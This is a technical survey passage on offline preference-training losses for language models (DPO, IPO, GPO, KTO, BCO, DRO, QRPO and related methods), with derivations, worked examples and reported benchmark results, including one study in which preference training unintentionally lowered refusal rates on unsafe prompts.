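Suppose judges have compared A with B once, and A won. DPO's loss keeps falling as A gains probability relative to B, so the best fit gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. But the true preference may be modest. If A's true reward is only 1 higher, B would win 27% of further comparisons. A separate reward model has the same problem in theory, since its best-fitting difference in reward is infinite.

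Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, is an attempt to fix this. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the general objective behind it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\left[\Psi\left(P(y\succ y')\right)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where μ is the behaviour policy and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Choosing Ψ(*q*) = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) gives DPO's objective, although, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out, only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. This function is 1 for a 73% chance of winning, 4.6 for 99% and infinite for 100%, and no finite penalty can balance an infinite reward. IPO uses Ψ(*q*) = *q*, which never exceeds 1.

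Write ρ for the log-ratio of the winning response minus that of the losing one. IPO's loss for a pair is then

$$\left(\rho-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the target for ρ is 5, so training pushes the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's toward about 148 times its original value and no further. The table shows the best policies when the reference policy gives A, B and C the same probability and the data contains three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C.

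| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| IPO, β = 1 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |
| DPO, any β | 100% | 0% | 0% |

IPO rewards a response's chance of beating a random opponent, *W*. The expected binary label is 2*W* − 1, so IPO with a penalty of β has the same ideal policy as training on expected binary labels with a penalty of 2β. IPO avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it has the same weaknesses as those labels when the size of the differences between returns matters.

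Like DPO, IPO does not account for responses that were never judged. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded responses but not the probability of either one.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the policy favours the winning response, because the result depends on the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy is twice as likely to produce the losing response as the winning one and β = 1, IPO's loss reaches zero when the losing response is still about 1.2 times as likely, because the penalty for leaving the reference policy is strong.

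### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Offline training can make preferred responses less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found it even when training on a single prompt with one-word answers, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

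| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred answer's probability | Opposing answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None among the main gainers |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In the second row, the probability mostly moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the other two rows, training the model to prefer one of two similar answers made it more likely to give an answer with a different or opposite meaning.

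Razin and colleagues trace this to how a language model scores words. A word's score is the inner product of its own vector with a vector that summarises the text so far. Training on a comparison moves the summary vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it usually say "Yes". Suppose each vector is a single number measuring agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is +1, so the training moves the summary towards agreement. If the summary moves by 2, the scores change by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −4 for "Never". Probabilities of 10%, 85% and 5% then become about 86%, 13% and 0.1%. The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 17 to 126, as the loss requires, even though "No" has become much less likely.

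For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. They add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, giving *h*⁺ for the preferred response and *h*⁻ for the rejected one. The score is *h*⁺·*h*⁻ − *h*⁺·*h*⁺. When they trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores. In the groups with the lowest scores, it rose.

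The effect can make training produce the opposite of its intended result. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, with refusals preferred to non-refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model determined which was preferred. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

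Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well, so limiting the gap between the two responses is not enough to prevent it. They think displacement may often be harmless on ordinary instruction-following data, since DPO has improved many models there.

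### A family of losses

DPO and IPO differ only in the function they apply to ρ. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places both in a family called GPO, in which the loss for a pair is *f*(βρ) for some convex function *f*. The paper takes these functions from research on binary classification, since predicting the winner of a pair is a classification problem.

| *f*(*x*), with *x* = βρ | Existing method | Effect when *x* is large |
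|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^−*x*) | DPO | Keeps widening the gap, more and more weakly |
| e^−*x* | – | The same |
| 1/(1 + e^*x*)² | – | The same |
| max(0, 1 − *x*) | SLiC | Stops at *x* = 1 |
| max(0, 1 − *x*)² | – | Stops at *x* = 1 |
| (*x* − 1)² | IPO, with β rescaled | Reverses beyond *x* = 1 |

Tang and colleagues extend the DPO argument to the whole family, proving that the policy that minimises any of these losses is the one we would get by fitting a reward model with the same *f* and then finding the best policy under a KL penalty. The ideal solution is therefore the same with or without a reward model, but it depends on *f*, which determines the reward the policy implicitly maximises.

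The last column orders the methods by how strongly they keep the policy close to the reference policy. Only the first three losses always decrease as the gap widens. The methods differ less near the start of training, because every smooth *f* behaves like a squared loss when ρ is close to zero. The pull towards the reference policy then has strength β|*f*″(0)/*f*′(0)|, which is β/2 for DPO and β for the squared loss. DPO therefore needs about twice the β to match the squared loss at first, and more later, when its loss flattens out.

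This pull differs from the KL penalty in the original objective. Near the start of training, the offline losses penalise ρ² on recorded responses. Tang and colleagues show that the KL penalty has the same gradient as a penalty on ρ² for responses the current policy has just written. The two penalties agree while the policy still writes responses like the recorded ones. In a summarisation experiment, they moved together when β was large, but much less closely when β was small and the policy moved further away.

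Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to correct the mismatch without generating new text. They multiply each pair's loss by π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) for both responses, so that pairs the current policy would write count for more. They also limit the weights, because a few huge ones could make training unstable. They report less deterioration during training, especially with a small β. But their proof averages over all the responses the reference policy could write, and weighting can't make up for responses missing from a real dataset.

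If β is well chosen, the choice of loss seems to make little difference to the best result. Tang and colleagues trained policies with all six losses and evaluated them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. Performance rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. The losses reached similar peaks at similar KL divergences, but the peaks occurred with β around 1 for the two squared losses and mostly around 10 for the others.

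### Curved losses and well-covered data

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) reaches a less neutral conclusion about the loss. It treats offline preference training as ordinary loss minimisation and examines how close a policy that nearly minimises the loss comes to a good policy. The target is the policy that minimises the expected loss for every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley-Terry judges, this is the π* from the derivation above.

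Suppose that a policy's loss is within ε of the lowest possible value. They prove that its KL divergence from the target is bounded, and for small ε the bound grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon/c}$$

The number *C* measures coverage. It is small if a policy whose implicit rewards are accurate on the recorded responses must also have accurate ones on the responses the target policy would write. The number *c* measures the curvature of the loss around the target. If the loss is nearly flat there, a policy can be far from the target and still have almost the same loss.

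The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss flattens exponentially as ρ grows. The same flattening made the bounds on learning from very consistent judges so large. The proof also assumes that log-probabilities are bounded and that the policy class contains the target.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts with each loss. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the summaries with the starting model's. Performance at first improved at a similar rate with both losses. With the logistic loss, it peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed fairly stable.

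By the end of training, the average ρ was about 73 with DPO and 4.7 with the squared loss. A value of 73 means the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's had grown by a factor of more than 10³¹. The curvature, measured with respect to βρ, was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for the squared loss. The probabilities of winning and losing responses both fell sharply with DPO but only mildly with the squared loss.

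These results conflict with GPO's less than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to 1, whereas DPO's best β in Tang and colleagues' main experiment was around 10. DPO may therefore have had too little regularisation, although 0.1 was the best of the values Agarwal and colleagues tried. Stopping at 2,000 steps would also have avoided most of the damage. The squared loss is safer for someone who can't tune β carefully or measure quality during training, but the evidence that it leads to a better final model is weaker.

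Agarwal and colleagues also tried leaving the reference policy out of the loss, which made the results slightly but consistently worse with the squared loss. They recommend choosing which responses to compare so that the data have good coverage, but this advice is based on the theorem, since their experiments didn't vary the data.

### Recovering a reward from a value function

DPO obtains a reward from a policy. In control tasks, inverse preference learning (IPL) obtains one from a value function. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, begin with the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Reversing it gives

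$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

If *Q* is 5 for an action, the next state has a value of 4 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. For a fixed policy, each *Q* function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so learning both is unnecessary. IPL adds up the implied rewards over each clip, puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts *Q* to fit the comparisons. It alternates these updates with updates of *V* from an ordinary offline algorithm, such as IQL, so that the values eventually describe a good policy.

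If every episode lasts one step, there is no next state, so the implied reward is just *Q*. Hejna and Sadigh show that in this case, IPL with a KL penalty becomes DPO.

With longer episodes, the arbitrary constant in the rewards becomes a problem. If γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of a task that never ends by 100, so values can keep growing during training without improving the fit. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on the squares of the implied rewards to prevent this. Without this penalty, IPL's score on the Hopper medium-replay data fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

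The Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) paper compares IPL with its own carefully tuned reward model on eight datasets with human judgements, using IQL for both. It counts IPL as equal or better on six datasets. But IPL's average score was 79.2, compared with 83.7 for the reward model, mainly because IPL scored 74.5 on Hopper medium-expert and the reward model scored 103.0. The case for IPL is therefore mostly that it is simpler, because it needs no separate reward network, and more consistent between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 rather than 8.2.

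### Binary labels and inverse preference learning

In Theorem A.3, Xu and colleagues compare two ways of learning *Q*. One runs *Q*-learning on binary labels, while the other is a simplified form of IPL that fits *Q* directly to the comparisons. Both use the implied reward

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

*Q*-learning on binary labels minimises the absolute difference between *r_Q* and the label. If *r_Q* always lies between −1 and 1, the error for a pair of *T*-step clips is

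$$2T-\left(\sum_{\tau^+}r_Q-\sum_{\tau^-}r_Q\right)$$

The direct method minimises *F* of the difference in brackets, where *F* is a decreasing function such as the Bradley-Terry loss. Both methods therefore want the preferred clip to have a higher implied return. The theorem has the same three parts as the earlier one about reward models, with *r_Q* in place of the fitted reward:

- If no state-action pair repeats in the dataset, both methods have the same best solution, a *Q* function whose implied rewards are +1 and −1.
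- If *F* is a straight line, the two optimisation problems are equivalent even with repeats.
- For any single pair of clips, the two gradients point in the same direction, but their lengths can differ.

As with reward models, the theorem therefore guarantees the same solution under the Bradley-Terry loss only if no steps repeat. The theorem's version of IPL also differs from the actual algorithm, which replaces the maximum over actions with IQL's estimate of *V* and the fixed bounds with a squared penalty.

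If no steps repeat and all clips have the same length, the squared penalty makes the best implied rewards smaller, but they still take just two values on the judged clips. For 20-step clips, the Bradley-Terry loss plus half the sum of squared rewards is lowest at about ±0.07. Shrinking all the rewards by the same factor doesn't change which policy has the highest return.

In theory, then, IPL and binary labelling are closely related. Yet binary labels did far better than IPL in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The theorem can't explain this gap because it describes solutions that fit every recorded pair perfectly, and a neural network trained for a limited time will generally not reach either method's solution.

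### Return or regret?

All the control methods so far assume that judges compare clips by their returns. Suppose a robot in a corridor loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a door, and it starts 5 steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that judges will be evenly split, but almost anyone would prefer the first clip.

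Regret distinguishes the two clips by measuring how much each clip's actions reduce the best return achievable from the starting state. At the start, the best possible return is −5. After two steps towards the door, the robot can still achieve −2 − 3 = −5, so the regret is 0. After two steps away, the best it can achieve is −2 − 7 = −9, so the regret is 4. If judges compare regret by the Bradley-Terry formula, they will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) also gives an example in which both clips return −2 and one has a regret of 4.

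In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) tested both assumptions on human judgements. The regret assumption described the judgements better, and reward functions fitted under it led to better performance. They also found that the change in state value over a clip helps explain people's choices beyond what the return explains. The evidence comes from simple grid worlds, where a person can easily see the best route. In a harder task, judges may not know what the best behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues left tests with deep learning to future work.

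If people compare regret, a reward model that assumes they compare returns will estimate the advantage *A**(*s*, *a*) = *Q**(*s*, *a*) − *V**(*s*) instead of the reward. The advantage is the negative of each step's regret. An exact estimate would still lead to the right behaviour, because the best action always has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages. But an error that adds a constant to every step could again reward dawdling or falling over.

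Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the regret assumption to remove both the reward and the value function. They work in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent also earns a bonus, scaled by α, for keeping its actions varied. The best policy then satisfies

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

They replace each advantage in the regret model with this log-probability. The loss for a pair is

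$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)-\alpha\sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right)$$

Training makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips, without solving a Bellman equation. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to one, which fixes the arbitrary constant. With unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the regret model, the method recovers the best policy.

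With a finite dataset, Hejna and colleagues' method has the same weakness as DPO. They point out that many policies can reach the same lowest loss, including some that put a lot of probability on actions missing from the dataset, so they also provide versions with a conservative penalty. On Meta-World tasks with camera images as input, their method matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it did better on five of six tasks.

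For language models, it usually makes no difference whether preferences are assumed to depend on return or regret. Without discounting or randomness, a clip's regret is the best return possible from its starting state, minus the sum of the clip's return and the best return still available from its final state. Two complete responses to the same prompt share a starting state, and no further reward follows either one. The response with the higher return therefore has the lower regret by the same amount, so both assumptions predict the same judgements. Robot clips often start and end in different states, so the choice of assumption matters much more for them.

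## How are language models trained on single responses marked good or bad?

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt because its derivation includes a term that depends only on the prompt, β log *Z*(*x*), and this term cancels only when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. If the dataset has a single response per prompt, marked good or bad, the term remains and is infeasible to compute directly.

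A method that trains on single marked responses therefore needs a baseline, a number used in place of this term. Researchers have estimated the baseline from the training batch, set it with a running average, trained a second network to predict it, or changed the rewards so that its value is known.

### The best policy for good and bad marks

Suppose a good response earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0. The reference policy produces a good response with probability 0.3, and the KL penalty has a weight β of 1. The formula for the best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β), so the total for good responses rises from 0.3 to 0.815 and the total for bad ones stays at 0.7. We then divide by the sum of these totals, *Z* = 1.515, so the best policy produces a good response with probability 0.815/1.515 = 0.54.

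For any success probability *p* under the reference policy, the best policy's success probability *p*\* satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 0.1, a common choice, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 22,000, and 0.3 becomes 0.9999.

Write *u* for the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Under the best policy, *u* equals the reward minus β log *Z*, so its ideal value depends on how hard the prompt is. With β = 1:

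| Reference policy's success | β log *Z* | Ideal *u*, good response | Ideal *u*, bad response | Midpoint | Best policy's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.07 | −0.93 | −0.43 | 0.96 |

Training should make a good response to a hard prompt much more likely, but it should hardly change the likelihood of a good response to an easy prompt, because the policy already produces such responses most of the time. A single mark per prompt isn't enough to determine how hard the prompt is. Pairs avoid this problem because the gap between good and bad is 1 at every level of difficulty.

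### KTO: a reference point from the batch

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them. KTO applies this to the implicit reward. The loss for one response is

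$$\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma(u-z)\right]\ \text{if good},\qquad \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma(z-u)\right]\ \text{if bad}$$

where λ_D and λ_U are weights for good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) responses, and the reference point *z* is the average implicit reward of the current policy's own responses, or β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. So *u* − *z* measures how much training has favoured this response compared with the policy's typical response. If training raises the probability of a good response in a way that also moves the rest of the policy a long way, *z* rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

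Estimating the divergence properly would require new responses from the model, which are slow to generate. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to the next prompt, so a question about tax might be paired with a recipe. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the original pairs because people or programs often chose those responses for being especially good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unrepresentative.

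All the responses in a batch share this reference point, so it can't reflect the difficulty of each prompt. It also doesn't estimate β log *Z*. In the example with a success probability of 0.3, the best policy's KL divergence is 0.12, whereas β log *Z* is 0.42. KTO therefore doesn't compute the best policy under a KL penalty. Its justification is the model of human value, which prospect theorists developed for money and which may not describe how people judge text.

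### BCO: a classifier with a shift

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the marks as an ordinary classification problem. Their method, BCO, uses the implicit reward minus a shift δ as the classifier's logit:

$$-\log\sigma(u-\delta)\ \text{if good},\qquad -\log\sigma(\delta-u)\ \text{if bad}$$

They connect this to DPO with a short inequality. Let *a* be the implicit reward of a good response and *b* that of a bad one. Then

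$$\frac{1}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-b)}=(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})=1+e^{b-a}+e^{-a}+e^{b}>1+e^{b-a}=\frac{1}{\sigma(a-b)}$$

The product σ(*a*)σ(−*b*) is therefore smaller than σ(*a* − *b*). Taking negative logarithms shows that the classifier's loss on the two responses is always greater than DPO's loss on the pair.

The bound can be loose. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, DPO's loss is 0.31 and the classifier's is 1.44, mostly because the classifier's loss penalises the bad response's positive implicit reward. Subtracting 1.5 from both rewards leaves DPO's loss unchanged, since it depends only on their difference, but lowers the classifier's to 0.95. The best shift for a pair is the midpoint of its two implicit rewards. BCO uses the midpoint between the average implicit reward for all good responses and the average for all bad ones, and updates it as a running average during training.

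Lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity beneath it, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. The bound is also less useful when the data are really unpaired. The inequality holds for any two numbers, so *a* and *b* can come from different prompts. But the classifier's loss then bounds a DPO loss that compares answers to different prompts, where the prompt-only terms don't cancel. In the table above, a good response to the easy prompt should have an implicit reward of 0.07 and a bad response to the hard prompt −0.02, a difference of only 0.09. No single shift separates good from bad equally well in every row.

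### Should the reference point be able to go below zero?

Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's rule against negative reference points limits training. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive and falls as the policy moves away from the reference. The threshold between good and bad responses should usually fall with it. The example supports this for realistic penalties. With β = 0.1 and a success probability of 0.3, the ideal implicit rewards are 0.12 for good responses and −0.88 for bad ones, so the midpoint is −0.38.

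In their experiments, KTO's reference point *z* fell to zero early in training and stayed there, and the policy ended up closer to the reference policy than with DPO or BCO. A classifier without a shift behaved much like KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected *z* to fall to zero when the model has already learned to imitate the good responses, as the models in these experiments had. They suggest setting *z* to zero in that case.

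KTO with *z* = 0 is the same as another method. Anchored preference optimisation (APO) is a family of losses that D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, designed to control whether each response becomes more or less likely. Its APO-zero loss for a pair is

$$-\sigma(u^{+})+\sigma(u^{-})$$

where *u*⁺ and *u*⁻ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Each term involves only one response, so the loss also works on single marks. Apart from a constant, this unpaired version is KTO with equal weights and a reference point of zero.

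KTO and BCO also give different weights to a response that the policy scores badly. The table shows the weight each loss gives a good response, depending on the response's implicit reward relative to the reference point.

| Relative implicit reward | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If someone marks a bad response good by mistake, KTO will barely train the model on it once its score is very low, while BCO will push hard to raise that score. But a model trained with KTO may also never learn a correctly marked response that is difficult to fit. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for noisy data and suggest a lower β and more passes over the data to reduce this underfitting.

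### DRO: a learned baseline

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, aim directly at the best policy under the KL penalty. Direct reward optimisation (DRO) trains a value function *V*(*x*) alongside the policy and minimises

$$\tfrac12\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-u(x,y)\right)^2$$

At the optimum, *V*(*x*) equals β log *Z*(*x*), so it would be 0.42 for the prompt with a success probability of 0.3. Richemond and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if the recorded responses include everything the reference policy might write. The link between *V* and the policy doesn't need to be enforced, because minimising the loss over both produces it.

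A record with one response per prompt is far from meeting this condition. If *V* memorised every prompt, it could predict 1 for prompts with a good response and 0 for prompts with a bad one, and the loss would be zero without any change to the policy. To be useful, *V* has to learn patterns that hold across prompts, such as that attempts at long proofs are usually bad and answers to simple factual questions are usually good.

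In ordinary online policy-gradient training, subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise without changing the average update. But with recorded responses, a wrong baseline biases the result. Setting *V* to zero in the example would give good responses a target of *u* = 1 and bad ones a target of 0. No policy can meet both targets, because the probabilities would add up to 1.515.

DRO beat KTO in tests with T5 language models trained on UltraFeedback, winning 63.4% of direct comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion, as judged by Google's PaLM 2. But DRO had more information, because it received numerical scores rather than binary marks, while KTO received only whether each score was above the batch average.

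Experiments that varied the baseline within DRO are more relevant. After 10,000 training steps on the smaller model, the win rate against the starting model was 72.1% with a single value for each batch and 76.6% when the value could vary within the batch. Using one network for both the policy and the value lowered the win rate from 76.6% to 55.5%. The baseline seems worth learning, but this requires a second network, and *V* and the policy have to improve together.

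### QRPO: rewards with a known baseline

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) changes the reward to avoid having to estimate the baseline. Before training, the reference policy generates some responses to each prompt, and a reward model or program scores them. The new reward for a recorded response is its quantile, the share of these reference responses that score no higher than it.

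If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. *Z* is then the same for every prompt:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

QRPO uses this value in a squared loss like DRO's. With β = 0.1, the baseline is 0.77, so training raises the probability of a response only if it is better than 77% of the reference policy's responses.

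Averaging e^(*r*/β) over a sample of raw scores would work poorly because rare high scores dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a reasonable estimate at β = 0.1 would need around e^100 responses per prompt. A rough estimate of the quantile needs far fewer. Their best Llama model on one of two chat datasets used a single reference response for each prompt. The estimated quantile is then 0 if the recorded response scored lower than the reference and 1 otherwise. As with binary reward labelling, each label is crude, but its average is the chance that the response beats a randomly chosen one.

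Quantiles work badly if the original reward has only two values. Suppose again that the reference policy succeeds 30% of the time. A good response has a quantile of 1, because no response scores higher. A bad response has a quantile of 0.7, because all the bad responses tie. The quantiles are no longer evenly spread, so the constant is wrong. At β = 0.1, it would give the good responses a total probability of 3. Matrenok and colleagues therefore give a separate formula for rewards with only a few values, and estimate how common each value is by counting.

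Counting makes the baseline right, but the quantiles still change the task. The gap between good and bad is now *p*, the reference policy's success probability, instead of 1. With β = 0.1:

| Reference policy's success | Quantile, bad response | Quantile, good response | Best policy's success, quantiles | Best policy's success, rewards of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.996 |
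| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

Training on quantiles would almost ignore hard prompts, where a rare good response is most valuable. For binary rewards, it makes more sense to keep the original reward and estimate *p*, since *Z* is 1 − *p* + *p*e^(1/β). Either way, someone has to mark new responses from the reference policy, so existing marks aren't enough. Matrenok and colleagues didn't focus on rewards with few possible values and don't say how noisy the method would be with them.

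QRPO did well with finer rewards. Researchers trained 225 models with each method, using Llama 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the best Llama models on two datasets, and the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' rewards.

| Method | Magpie-Air | UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
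| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 30.2 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 26.1 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 22.3 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 32.7 |

With Mistral the methods were closer, and QRPO tied with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback. Training on comparisons allows the probabilities of responses to drift, a problem that Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Giving each response a fixed target may not prevent this, because with a small β, QRPO's own targets require most recorded responses to become less likely. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at β = 0.0003 and warn that this setting gives no control over where the lost probability goes.

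### Splitting comparisons into single marks

Most public datasets contain comparisons, so researchers usually test these methods by marking each winner good and each loser bad, then discarding the pairing. Binary reward labelling does the same with robot clips. The first large tests of these methods date from 2024.

Ethayarajh and colleagues first tried a very simple method. They ran a variant of PPO on recorded responses, with a reward of +1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones, and used no reward model or fresh samples. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion on three combined public preference datasets. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with those used for imitation training.

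This method matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, where it did significantly worse, and it was sensitive to its settings. But for models of up to 7 billion parameters, neither method improved much on imitation alone, so matching DPO there is weak evidence that the binary rewards were good enough.

After imitation training, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without imitation training, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, partly because the DPO models began to ramble. The tuning didn't favour KTO, since all the methods used DPO's default learning rate and KTO usually works best with a rate two to ten times as high.

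The clearest gains were in reasoning. The next table shows results for Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO on both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 |
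| KTO on one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with *z* = 0 (unpaired APO-zero) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 |

KTO did much better than DPO even when trained on one response per prompt, half as many responses as DPO used. KTO's advantage therefore didn't depend on seeing both responses in a pair. On general knowledge and programming tests, the two methods differed by less than one point. DPO barely improved on the starting model in this experiment, so the large gap may be due as much to this DPO run as to KTO.

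Another test compared responses from Mistral-7B models trained on the OpenAssistant dataset with the dataset's own responses. The DPO model won 60.0% of the time, the KTO model 65.2%, and a KTO model trained on one response per prompt 63.1%. The one-response model used 72% less data, but the margins of error, about 3.7 points each way, are too wide to rank it above the DPO model.

KTO did less well in the experiments in the 2025 conference version of BCO's paper, which used two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o as the judge. On pairs from the UltraFeedback and Capybara datasets, KTO improved on imitation but usually fell short of DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO. The logarithmic loss that had hurt KTO in 2024 therefore worked well with BCO's shift. Neither team tested KTO's loss with that shift, so it isn't clear whether the shape of the loss or the reference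 point matters more.

The same researchers then used HelpSteer2, where each response has a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. They marked a response good if it scored 4 and bad otherwise, and gave DPO the corresponding pairs without ties. BCO had a higher win rate than DPO on all four models. These are results for the two instruction-trained models on standard benchmarks:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
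|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is uncertain because the margins of error are about two points or more each way. IPO, which trains on pairs, beat BCO on AlpacaEval for both models.

The HelpSteer2 marks also show when both responses in a pair were bad, which can't be learned by splitting a comparison into one good and one bad response. Of the 14,442 responses in the 7,221 pairs, 38.65% were good. Since no pair contained two good responses, about 1,640 pairs must have contained two bad ones. From these pairs, DPO still learned to favour the better response, while BCO learned to avoid both.

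D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain why the missing information can do harm. Suppose a dataset's winners score 8 out of 10 and its losers 6, but the model already writes responses that score 9. Training the model to write the winners because they are marked good would make it worse. This is a real risk because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the winners in UltraFeedback. For this situation they propose another loss, APO-down, which requires paired responses and makes both less likely, but reduces the loser's probability more.

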